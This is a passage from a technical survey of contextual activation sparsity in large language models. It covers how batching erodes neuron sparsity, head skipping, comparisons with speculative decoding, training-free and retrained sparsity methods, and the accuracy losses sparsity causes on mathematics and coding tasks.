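If p = 5% and each sequence's active neurons were independent of the others', a batch of 64 sequences would use 96% of the neurons, leaving a union sparsity of 4%. Real sequences are not independent in this way, since some neurons are active far more often than others. The last column of the table assumes that every sequence uses the same 2.5% of the neurons and that the other half of each sequence's 5% is drawn independently.

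| Sequences in the batch | Neurons used if each sequence needs 1% | Neurons used if each needs 5% | Neurons used if each needs 5%, half of them shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 12% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% | 36% |
| 64 | 47% | 96% | 82% |

Measurements on real models show that the neurons activated by different tokens in a batch overlap more than they would if chosen independently, but this only delays the loss of savings as the batch grows. Shrestha and colleagues found that the early layers of OPT-66B, where a token activates under 1% of the neurons on average, stay fairly sparse in large batches, while deeper layers use more of their neurons as the batch grows. In a Llama 2 7B model converted to ReLU, the sparsity disappeared quickly with larger batches, with no clear difference between early and late layers.

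PowerInfer ran on average 6.1 times as fast as llama.cpp for batches smaller than 32, and 4.4 times as fast at 32. PowerInfer also gains from dividing the work between the processors, and its baseline is held back by a slow CPU, so these speedups don't show that neuron sparsity still helps with larger batches. According to *Vortex*, skipping small activations on existing hardware is useful in practice only at a batch size of 1. The paper proposes a new chip design in which this kind of sparsity gives a 1.37-fold speedup and remains useful for batches of fewer than 16.

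Liu and colleagues suggested grouping similar inputs so that the inputs in each group share more active neurons. Shrestha and colleagues doubt that a server could find such groups among unpredictable requests, and note that Herd, an earlier system based on this idea, used batches of at most four.

A prompt causes the same problem even with a single user, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. PowerInfer therefore switches to ordinary dense computation for long prompts. Its speedup could be as low as 1.07 times when a long prompt led to an answer of fewer than eight tokens.

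### Choosing heads for each sequence

Attention behaves differently because every sequence has its own KV cache. A 16-bit cache for OPT-175B takes up about 4.7 MB per token, or 9 GB for a sequence of 1,920 tokens. That is small next to the 330 GB of weights, but 64 such sequences need 580 GB. The server reads the weights once for the whole batch but must read each sequence's cache separately, so in large batches of long sequences, reading the caches takes most of the time.

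Each sequence has its own cache, so skipping a head for one sequence avoids reading that head's part of the cache, whichever heads the other sequences use. Head sparsity therefore does not shrink as the batch grows, unlike neuron sparsity. Polar Sparsity, a method by Shrestha and colleagues, uses this difference by relying mainly on skipping neurons for small batches and heads for large ones.

Before each attention block, a small one-layer network called a router scores the heads. The system keeps the highest-scoring heads for each sequence and lists them in a table for the GPU kernel. In ordinary batched attention, each group of GPU threads handles one head of one sequence. The modified kernel starts groups only for the selected heads, and each group uses the table to find which keys and values to read. Earlier methods first copied the selected part of the cache into a smaller buffer, which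 added memory traffic. With 30% of OPT-66B's heads active, the new kernel was 2.8 times as fast as full attention, compared with an ideal of 3.3.

Polar Sparsity still computes keys and values for every head at every token. It therefore skips fewer weights, but the cache is always complete and doesn't need the kind of repair Deja Vu uses. It also keeps all the heads in the first layer, because that layer had the highest importance score in a range of models.

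Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Skipping one head doesn't avoid reading the shared keys and values from the cache if another head in the group uses them, so Polar Sparsity skips whole groups. This is less precise than skipping individual heads, since a skipped group may contain an important head.

Shrestha and colleagues used accuracy on nine tasks to choose how much of the model to keep active. The table gives average accuracy and the highest generation speedup over the full model. In the OPT models, they silenced MLP neurons as well as attention heads.

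| Model | Kept | Full accuracy | Sparse accuracy | Tokens per sequence | Highest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 50% of heads | 53.1% | 52.4% | 1,920 | 1.83 |
| OPT-66B | 30% of heads | 57.0% | 56.0% | 1,920 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% of heads | 60.8% | 59.4% | 3,968 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.5% of groups | 72.4% | 71.2% | 8,192 | 1.51 |

The difference between the two OPT models matches their perplexities, which rose far more in the smaller model when only 30% of the heads were kept. Keeping at least 50% did not raise perplexity drastically in any of the models tested. Size is not the only factor, because Llama 3.1 70B has to keep a larger share than either OPT model. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to its grouped attention.

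The accuracy losses are described as within 1%, but the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 70B averages both fell by more than one percentage point. Losses on harder tasks were larger than these averages show.

The speedups grow with batch size, whereas those from neuron sparsity shrink. For OPT-66B, Polar Sparsity was 1.66 times as fast as the full model with one sequence and 2.2 times as fast with 64. At large batch sizes it was up to twice as fast as Deja Vu's method. The 1.51-fold speedup for Llama 3.1 70B is close to the 1.6-fold speedup expected if reading the cache took all the time and the system skipped 37.5% of it. A much larger gain would therefore require skipping more groups.

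Timings of individual OPT-66B blocks show why skipping neurons adds so little at this scale. In a batch of 64, keeping half of the heads saved about 1.4 ms in an attention block, after subtracting the time taken to choose them. Skipping neurons in an MLP block saved about 0.2 ms under similar conditions, partly because the MLP router takes four times as long as the attention router.

### Comparison with speculative decoding

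Speculative decoding addresses the same memory bottleneck differently. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. The large model keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first one it rejects. With the standard acceptance rule, the generated text follows the same probabilities as text from the large model alone. Contextual sparsity doesn't guarantee this, because silencing any unit can change the probabilities.

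Direct comparisons are scarce. Song and colleagues found PowerInfer 6.2 times as fast on average as SpecInfer, a speculative decoding system, on the PC with the RTX 4090. But the models were too large for the GPU, and SpecInfer spent over 95% of its time moving weights while checking the drafts. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods compare on a GPU that can hold the whole model, where Deja Vu achieved speedups of 1.8 to 2 times and SVDP 1.8 times.

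Alizadeh and colleagues added speculative decoding to their flash system, which reduced the time per token for OPT-6.7B from 84 to 60 ms, a speedup of 1.4 times. They report that speculative decoding usually gives a speedup of 1.58 times. Some loss is expected because checking several tokens together creates a small batch, and different tokens can need different neurons. About 3% of this model's neurons are active for each token, so five tokens with unrelated neurons would need about 14% of them. Serbin and colleagues say their predictors also need changes to work with multi-token prediction, which processes several tokens at once too.

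Speculative decoding is the safer choice when the model fits on the GPU and its output must not change. Skipping neurons has a clearer advantage when most of the model is stored in slow memory, because fewer weights have to be moved for each token.

### Use outside research

Companies have taken part in this research. Alizadeh and colleagues work at Apple, some of the SVDP team work at Huawei, and part of the work on Polar Sparsity took place during an internship at NVIDIA. These papers report experiments, not products in use. Shrestha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the use of sparsity and pruning in production language models "remains limited", and attributed this to irregular memory access and methods that do not carry over well to other workloads.

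The systems tested in 2026 suggest that skipping individual neurons could be useful on personal and other local devices, which usually serve one user at a time. SVDP is designed for such devices. It runs within vLLM, a widely used inference program, and Serbin and colleagues also tested its MLP code on a Huawei chip. For larger batches, they cite earlier work in which selecting whole groups of neurons, as mixture-of-experts models do, outperformed selecting neurons one by one. Released models such as Nemotron 3 Nano already select neurons in groups.

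## Sparsity in models without ReLU, 2023 to 2026

The high sparsity of OPT-175B depends on ReLU, which most later models do not use. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) counted the zeros in the input to the last weight matrix of each MLP block. Zeros made up 96 to 97% of this input in OPT models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, but only 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which has a gated MLP with SiLU.

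Many of the nonzero values might still be too small to matter, but switching a trained model to ReLU without retraining greatly reduces its accuracy. *CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaced SiLU with ReLU in Mistral 7B this way, and average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 69.9% to 32.3%. ReLU removes all of SiLU's negative outputs, including the larger ones, and keeps positive outputs close to zero. Researchers have since tried retraining models with ReLU, zeroing the smallest values whatever their sign, and training models to work with few neurons.

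### Putting ReLU back

Mirzadeh and colleagues first tested whether ReLU makes a model worse. SiLU, GELU and ReLU all roughly fit the formula

f(z) = z / (1 + e^(−βz))

where β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, and very large values approach ReLU. The researchers trained OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using different values of β. The models performed about equally well, but those with a higher β were sparser.

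"ReLU Strikes Back" converts existing models in two stages. The first stage replaces the activation function with ReLU and retrains the model on 30 billion tokens. The second adds a ReLU after each normalisation step, so that the inputs of the attention and MLP blocks also contain zeros, and uses 50 billion tokens. These amounts are 3% and 5% of the trillion tokens used to train Llama.

| Model | Zeros in the last matrix's input | Zeros in the MLP block's input | Operations per token (billions) | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
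|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 0% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, first stage | 94% | 0% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, second stage | 95% | 56% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, first stage | 62% | 0% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, second stage | 65% | 67% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

After conversion to ReLU, Falcon became almost as sparse as OPT, but Llama did not. Retraining hardly changed the distribution of the values that enter the activation function, so the original model largely determines how sparse the converted one will be. Mirzadeh and colleagues raised sparsity to as much as 90% by shifting these values downwards before applying ReLU. They suggest that longer retraining would close the remaining gap in accuracy, which was wider on some tasks than on average. Falcon's accuracy on LAMBADA, for example, fell from 74.5% to 67.6%.

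Two later projects, ProSparse and Turbo Sparse, made converted models sparser with methods such as penalties on activations. *R-Sparse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such retraining has reached sparsities of up to 90% but can take as many as 150 billion tokens, or about a month on 64 A100 GPUs.

### Zeroing small values without retraining

CATS keeps SiLU and zeroes the gate outputs closest to zero. Lee and colleagues run the model on 500 text samples, record the absolute values of SiLU(gᵢ · x) in each MLP block, and choose a threshold t so that the desired share of these values falls below it. During generation, the model computes the whole gate vector, silences every neuron whose gate output has an absolute value below t, and skips those neurons' up-projection and output weights.

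| Model | Full | 50% of neurons silenced | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.9% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 47.6% |

At 50% sparsity, CATS made token generation about 15% faster. The gain is small partly because the model still reads all the gate weights, so silencing half of the neurons skips only a third of the MLP's weights. The rule can also drop the wrong neurons, because it ignores the up-projection. With t = 0.3, it silences a neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an up-projection of 10, whose product is 1, but keeps a neuron with values of 0.5 and 0.2, whose product is 0.1.

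Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, choose neurons once per prompt instead of once per token. Their method, GRIFFIN, relies on a pattern they call flocking, in which the same neurons tend to be relatively active at every token of a text. The model processes the prompt with all its neurons. GRIFFIN then scores neuron i by

sᵢ = √( Σₜ (zₜᵢ / ‖zₜ‖)² )

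where zₜ is the vector of neuron activations at token t, and zₜᵢ is its i-th entry. Dividing by the length of zₜ gives every token the same influence. The model keeps the highest-scoring half of the neurons in each block and generates the whole answer with them.

| Llama 2 7B | CoQA (questions about a passage, F1) | XSum (summaries, ROUGE-1) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.4 | 27.2 | 57.2% |
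| Half the neurons, chosen for each prompt | 77.2 | 24.8 | 57.1% |
| Half the neurons, the same for every prompt | 56.6 | 9.7 | 57.1% |

F1 and ROUGE-1 both measure word overlap with a reference text. The fixed set, which contains the neurons with the longest weight vectors, does as well as GRIFFIN on HellaSwag but far worse when the model generates text, so the useful neurons depend on the prompt. Dong and colleagues also found that, in most layers, different Wikipedia passages shared few of their top neurons. But flocking appeared even with randomised inputs, so it does not require meaningful text.

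*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a third method, TEAL, which zeroes small entries in the inputs to all seven weight matrices in a layer. TEAL uses ordinary text to set a threshold for each matrix. When the absolute value of an input entry is below the threshold, the model skips the weights that would multiply it. These entries correspond to neurons only in the input to the last MLP matrix, so TEAL's percentages measure the share of weights skipped rather than the share of heads and neurons silenced.

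Some matrices tolerate sparsity better than others. An algorithm starts from zero sparsity and repeatedly makes one matrix sparser, each time choosing the one that adds the least error to the layer's output. In Llama 3 70B, the last of the three MLP matrices in each block tolerated the most sparsity. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Full | 40% of weights skipped | 50% | 65% |
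|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.0% | 61.3% | 60.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.1% | 66.2% | 63.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.4% | 79.3% | 78.3% | 73.1% |

TEAL generated text up to 1.8 times as fast at 50% sparsity. It did much better than CATS at the same overall sparsity, because CATS can skip weights in only two matrices. To skip 40% of the weights in Llama 2 7B, CATS had to silence about 90% of the neurons, which raised perplexity from 5.07 to 43.8. TEAL raised it only to 5.22. TEAL did the most damage when applied to the first few tokens of a text, which its developers attribute to attention sinks.

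R-Sparse replaces the contribution of the small entries with an approximation. If x_L contains the entries of x above the threshold and x_S the rest, R-Sparse computes

xW ≈ x_L W + x_S AB

where A and B are two narrow matrices whose product approximates W. The model reads only some rows of W, plus the much smaller A and B. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, Zhang and colleagues report performance comparable to the full model at 50% sparsity, with generation up to 43% faster.

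An earlier experiment by the same team suggests why this helps. In Llama 2 7B, they rounded all activations below a cut-off to a few fixed values. Using two values instead of one largely restored accuracy on two tasks, even with 90% of the activations rounded. The small activations therefore matter together, but the model does not need their exact values. This resembles the finding that a stored average can replace the output of some attention heads.

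None of these rules depends on how large the skipped weights are. *WINA* (2025), short for Weight Informed Neuron Activation, ranks each entry by its absolute value times the length of the weight vector it multiplies.

### Training models to be sparse

Some developers have returned to exact zeros by using squared ReLU. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model that combines attention and MLP blocks with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. On average, 92.7% of its MLP activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training, without any penalty to encourage sparsity.

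Google's Gemma 3n has layers designed for activation sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues connect these layers with Spark Transformer, a 2025 design for sparse MLP and attention blocks. Several researchers worked on both Spark Transformer and *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*.

Models that already use SwiGLU can also learn to work with fewer neurons. *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) ranks neurons by their gate values, as CATS does, but keeps a fixed number at each token and retrains the whole model under this limit. A neuron left out at one token receives no update from that token but can be selected at later ones. The table shows average accuracy on eight tasks for three Llama 3 models after about 30 billion tokens of retraining.

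| Model | Accuracy: original | 75% silenced | 85% silenced | Perplexity: original | 75% silenced | 85% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.1% | 9.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| 3B | 62.6% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 7.8 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 8B | 67.7% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 6.2 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

Retraining made a large difference. Without it, the 8B model at 75% sparsity scored 51.0% with CATS and 57.0% with R-Sparse, the best of the three training-free methods tested. Retraining also changed which signal was best for choosing neurons. In the original 3B model, ranking by the up-projection beat ranking by the gate by 9.8 points at 85% sparsity. After retraining on 10 billion tokens, ranking by the gate was better by 1.5 points.

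The accuracy figures probably understate how much sparsity harms the models, because Yin and Li compare the sparse models with the original ones, not with dense models that received the same extra training. That training seems to have helped on some tasks, since the 1B model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 60.4% to 67.4% at 75% sparsity. Perplexity rose by 23 to 28% at the same sparsity. Some of this increase could come from retraining on a different mix of text, but the total is far above the 1% limit in *Sparsing Law*.

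### How much each part of the block can lose

Szatkowski and colleagues compared 13 pretrained models using the same rule for all of them. Their rule, called top-p, keeps the largest entries that make up a share p of a vector's total absolute value. Take the vector

(5, −2.5, 1, 0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0)

whose absolute values add up to 10. With p = 0.9, the kept entries must add up to at least 9. The three largest reach only 8.5, so the rule keeps four and zeroes the other four, a sparsity of 50%. With p = 0.75, two entries are enough, and the sparsity is 75%. If all eight entries were equal in size, p = 0.9 would keep every one of them. The rule therefore zeroes more entries when the total is concentrated in a few.

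The researchers applied the same p to every layer and varied it to find each model's critical sparsity, at which the model still kept 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks. They did this separately for four vectors in the MLP block: the input x, the gate vector with entries SiLU(gᵢ · x), the up-projection vector with entries uᵢ · x, and the intermediate vector, which is the elementwise product of the gate and up-projection vectors. Zeroing an entry of the intermediate vector silences a neuron completely.

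| Pretrained model | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.5% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.1% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.0% | 17.2% | 29.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.4% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 71.2% |
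| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.9% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.1% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 65.7% |

The intermediate vector could be made the most sparse in every model, which makes sense because it depends on both the gate and the up-projection. But computing it takes about two thirds of the block's operations, so these figures describe oracle selection. A practical system would need a predictor to approach them.

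In 10 of the 13 models, the gate tolerated less sparsity than the input, even though computing the gate requires reading a third of the MLP's weights. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore recommend zeroing input entries, as TEAL does, when retraining is not an option. They expect gates to become more useful in models above about 30 billion parameters.

### Model size and training

Critical sparsity rose with model size most clearly in Gemma 3, where it went from 50% to 74% for the intermediate vector. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, whose 3B model tolerated more sparsity than its 7B and 32B models, possibly because the width and depth of Qwen models do not consistently grow together. Szatkowski and colleagues also measured effective rank, which estimates the number of independent directions in a set of activation vectors. Effective rank fell relative to the length of the vectors as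 models grew, which suggests that larger models have more redundancy.

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo and colleagues studied models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. As models trained on more data, the share of active neurons fell in ReLU models but rose in SiLU models. Model size had little effect on the level that sparsity approached. This may not contradict the trend in Gemma 3, because the two studies used different measures and *Sparsing Law* covered only small models.

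Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and 62% in Llama 3.1 8B. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences between pretrained and tuned models as consistent across families, but tuning lowered this vector's critical sparsity in four of the six Qwen2.5 models. In the 3B model, it fell from 71% to 60%.

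They also compared the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B with one that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The reasoning version was slightly more robust on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and moderate sparsity improved its score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. But its accuracy fell faster than the ordinary version's on a corrected edition of MMLU. Sparsity also tended to make its answers longer. Some exceeded the length limit, and the extra length would offset part of any gain in speed.

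Mixture-of-experts models are also sparse inside each expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, the experts tolerated at least as much sparsity as dense models, and the average sparsity they tolerated hardly varied between tasks. A few experts tolerated far more than the others in their layer. If half of the neurons in each chosen expert were silenced, the model would use about 3% of its MLP neurons for each token (8/128 × 50%). Most of that reduction would come from routing each token to only 8 experts.

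Diffusion language models fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. In LLaDA-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B, the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector averaged 68% on ten tasks. The average for Llama 3.1 8B was 52%, but on a different set of tasks. On three shared tasks, LLaDA tolerated only slightly more sparsity. Its active neurons changed too much between passes for the model to reuse one selection, except perhaps in the earliest layers.

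### Newer models and the distance from 95%

In *Prox*, Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including some released in 2026. They first used oracle selection, keeping the neurons with the largest intermediate values. Silencing 70% of neurons this way raised perplexity by less than 3% in most models.

They then compared methods that do not have this information in advance. Prox uses a 4-bit copy of the gate and up-projection weights to estimate which neurons matter, then computes those neurons with the original weights. COUNTDOWN works like CATS but ranks neurons by the up-projection. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's average scores on six tasks; the full model scored 70.9. Sparsity here is the share of the MLP's computation that each method saves.

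| Method | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 61.8 | 57.0 | 43.5 | not possible |
| COUNTDOWN | 67.0 | 62.6 | 55.1 | not possible |
| TEAL | 70.0 | 69.6 | 68.2 | 61.2 |
| Prox | 70.4 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 63.0 |

CATS and COUNTDOWN can save at most two thirds of the computation because they always compute one of the three matrices in full. Prox was the best method on all ten models at 70%, but its losses varied widely. Gemma 3 12B fell from 77.9 to 74.8, and Qwen3 4B from 71.1 to 58.7.

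The distribution of the values helps explain why much higher sparsity is difficult without retraining. Liu and colleagues found that the intermediate vector roughly follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The block's input is closer to a normal distribution. If the smallest share p of the entries of a Laplace-distributed vector is set to zero, the share of its energy that remains is

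(1 − p)(a² + 2a + 2) / 2, where a = −ln(1 − p)

| Entries set to zero | Energy left, Laplace | Energy left, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 93% |
| 70% | 88% | 78% |
| 95% | 42% | 28% |

Removing half of the intermediate values eliminates almost none of their energy, but removing 95% eliminates more than half. OPT avoids this loss because most of its values are already zero. These figures are rough because real activations do not follow either distribution exactly and a neuron's effect also depends on its output weights.

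Pretrained models with gated MLPs fall well short of the 95% sparsity reported for OPT-175B. To limit the loss of accuracy to 1% with oracle selection, Llama 3.1 8B has to keep 48% of its neurons, whereas OPT-175B kept 5%. Gemma 3 27B has to keep 26%, or 16% after instruction tuning. Training brings models much closer to 95% sparsity. Nemotron-H-8B has about 7% nonzero activations, and the 1B and 3B Llama models that Yin and Li trained at 85% sparsity lost about two more points of accuracy when run at 95%.

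## Tasks on which silencing does damage, 2024 to 2026

Most of the early evidence for contextual sparsity came from tests in which the model wrote almost nothing. In *SIRIUS*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead had sparse models write computer programs, reasoned answers and solutions to mathematics problems. Scores on several of these tasks fell sharply at a level of sparsity that did little harm to summaries or answers about a given text.

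### Reading a passage and solving a problem

Zhou and colleagues silenced half of the MLP neurons and kept every attention head, using two selection rules. The first follows GRIFFIN and uses the prompt to choose one set of neurons to keep for the whole answer. The second follows CATS and uses the gate values to choose a new set at every token. The table shows scores in per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

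| Task | Full model | One set per prompt | New set per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.5 | 38.6 | 58.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 56.0 | 20.7 | 45.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions, with written reasoning) | 62.3 | 55.6 | 53.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, F1) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 75.8 |

The CoQA scores come from the paper's appendix. The main table lists higher scores for the two sparse versions, but these are identical to the appendix's scores for a different model, the untuned Llama 3 8B. The loss on CoQA is small with either set of scores. News summaries also kept their scores, even when the model used fewer than 20% of its neurons. Those scores measure word overlap with a reference summary, so they would miss many factual errors.

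In a 70B model, the per-prompt rule lowered GSM8K accuracy from 90.1% to 74.1%, below the full 8B model's 76.1% in the same test. The sparse 70B model still used about 42 billion parameters per token, about five times as many as the 8B model. In a second run on fewer questions, the sparse 70B model scored slightly higher than the 8B model, so the two are best treated as about equally accurate. Choosing a new set for each token raised the sparse 70B model's score to 87.3%, well above the 8B model's.

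### How one token spoils an answer

Zhou and colleagues compared the written solutions of the full and sparse 8B models. The sparse model usually took the same approach and often wrote the same number of sentences before its first mistake. Its mistakes were mostly wrong calculations or reasoning steps, with an occasional senseless statement. After a mistake, it continued coherently as if the mistaken step were correct.

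A simple calculation shows how rare such mistakes can be and still do great damage. Suppose a solution has 150 tokens, and each has an independent probability ε of containing an error that ruins the answer. The share of previously correct answers that survive is then

(1 − ε)¹⁵⁰

The per-prompt rule preserved 51% of the full model's GSM8K score, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.45%, or one fatal error in about 220 tokens. The same error rate would spoil a one-token answer less than half a per cent of the time. Length alone doesn't cause the damage, since a wrong word in a summary rarely makes the next sentence wrong.

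The researchers tested whether a few tokens were responsible by having the full model check each token the sparse model generated and replace those to which it assigned a low probability. Replacing about 6% of the tokens recovered most of the lost GSM8K accuracy, and replacing 11% recovered all of it. Llama 2 7B Chat needed about 10%. These percentages are far higher than the 0.45% in the calculation, probably because many of the replaced tokens differed from the full model's choice only in harmless wording.

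### Correcting the sparse model

In the correction method, Sirius, the sparse model writes a block of, say, 16 tokens, and the full model checks the whole block in one pass instead of running at every token. On an A100 GPU, this pass takes about as long as processing one token. The full model accepts tokens until it reaches one whose probability it puts below a threshold, usually 10%. It replaces that token with its own and discards the rest of the block. It also overwrites the sparse model's entries in the KV cache with its own, so later tokens build on more accurate keys and values.

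If the sparse model uses a share s of the weights, blocks have n tokens, and the full model accepts a tokens per check on average, the weights read per token of output, as a share of the full model, are

((n − 1)s + 1) / a

For Llama 3 8B Instruct with one set per prompt, s = 0.65, n = 16 and a = 15.2, which gives 0.71. Sirius reached this acceptance rate by letting the sparse model generate up to eight alternative continuations at once. GSM8K accuracy rose from 38.4% to 70.5%, and HumanEval from 20.7% to 52.4%. In a similar configuration on an A100, Sirius took 11.1 ms per token, compared with 9.6 ms for the sparse model alone and 13.3 ms for the full one. For a 70B model stored in CPU memory, Sirius cut the time per token from 5.7 to 3.7 seconds and scored 87.2% on GSM8K.

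Sirius resembles speculative decoding but accepts any token that is reasonably likely under the full model, so it does not preserve the full model's probabilities. This leniency makes it fast. In a test of the per-token rule, raising the threshold from 10% to 50% increased accuracy from 74.0% to 76.8%, close to the full model's 78.0%, but reduced the average number of accepted tokens from 14.6 to 8.5. With blocks of 16, the formula puts resource use at 0.85 times that of running the full model throughout for the lower threshold, and 1.46 times for the higher one.

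A system could use less compute by calling the full model only when the sparse one was unsure. Zhou and colleagues tried this and found that the sparse model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, because it was often confident when it made a mistake. Thresholds based on its probabilities led to a check about every four tokens. They illustrated the problem with individual examples and did not measure calibration, but the result suggests that a user could not rely on low confidence to reveal the damage.

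### Better-trained models and larger models

Zhou and colleagues also concluded that, among models of similar size, better-trained ones lose more accuracy. They compared Llama 3 with the older Llama 2 on GSM8K, again with half of the neurons silenced.

| Model | Full accuracy | One set per prompt | New set per token | Share of score lost, per prompt | Share of score lost, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
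| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 36.4% | 64.8% | 51% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 18.6% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 18% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.1% | 76.5% | 88.6% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 45.1% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 13% | 14% |

Llama 2 7B originally scored only 18.6 points, so it could not have lost 38 points as Llama 3 8B did. As shares of the original scores, the two small models' losses still differ greatly under the per-prompt rule but are nearly equal under the per-token rule. For the 70B models, the per-token result contradicts the claim, since Llama 3 loses less than Llama 2 both in points and as a share of its original score. The scores are consistent with a sample of 264 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

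The best support for the claim comes from the results at higher sparsity. With 70% of neurons silenced at each token, Llama 3 8B fell to 2.7%, below the 12.1% of Llama 2 7B. The 70B models again showed the opposite pattern, with Llama 3 at 73.9% and Llama 2 at 26.9%.

Later results are also mixed. *RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested several per-token methods on 11 benchmarks, skipping half of the computation in the attention and MLP weight matrices. With TEAL, the average score fell by 4.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.8 in Llama 2 7B and 2.9 in Qwen3 8B. With WINA, the losses were 5.4, 1.7 and 4.5 points, in the same order. Qwen3 started from a much higher average than Llama 2, 76.4% against 47.1%, and lost about as many points with TEAL but more with WINA.

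Even where the claim holds, it is compatible with the finding that larger models tolerate more sparsity, because one comparison varies the amount of training and the other varies model size. Adding neurons while keeping the training similar may leave more of them unnecessary for any one token, while training a network of fixed size for longer may put more of its neurons to use. Luo and colleagues found that the share of active neurons rises with training data in SiLU models, which fits this account. The results in the table also fit, since under the per-prompt rule Llama 3 loses half of its score at 8B but only a sixth at 70B. But Llama 2 and Llama 3 differ in other ways besides training, so these comparisons cannot isolate its effect.

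### Reasoning models and very long outputs

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so even rare errors could ruin their solutions, but they also have more chances to notice and correct a mistake. The only direct evidence comes from Szatkowski and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, which gave mixed results. Sparsity tended to lengthen the model's answers.

Methods that skip context tokens, rather than heads or neurons, cause a similar lengthening. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test.

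| Method | Context tokens read per step | Accuracy | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | all | 74.5% | 15,100 tokens |
| Quest | 2,000 | 13.3% | 30,000 tokens |
| Quest | 4,000 | 44.2% | 22,900 tokens |
| SeerAttention-R | 2,000 | 56.6% | 19,800 tokens |
| SeerAttention-R | 4,000 | 72.3% | 16,300 tokens |

Poor selection doubled the length of the output, which would cancel a twofold gain in speed per token. *Less Is More* (2025) found the same tendency and attributes it to accumulating selection errors. Such errors need not accumulate, since Joshi and colleagues found that quality on AIME 2025 remained largely stable over extremely long outputs when models read only a small part of the context. They also found that the models' tolerance for this changed little as the context grew.

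How well a statically pruned model reasons can depend on the text used to choose which weights to remove. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), a 1.5B reasoning model with half its weights removed scored 35.6% on 500 competition mathematics problems when ordinary web text guided the pruning, and 66.4% when chains of reasoning did. Many contextual methods set their thresholds or train their predictors on web text, so they may be poorly tuned for reasoning too.

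### Knowledge that becomes unreachable

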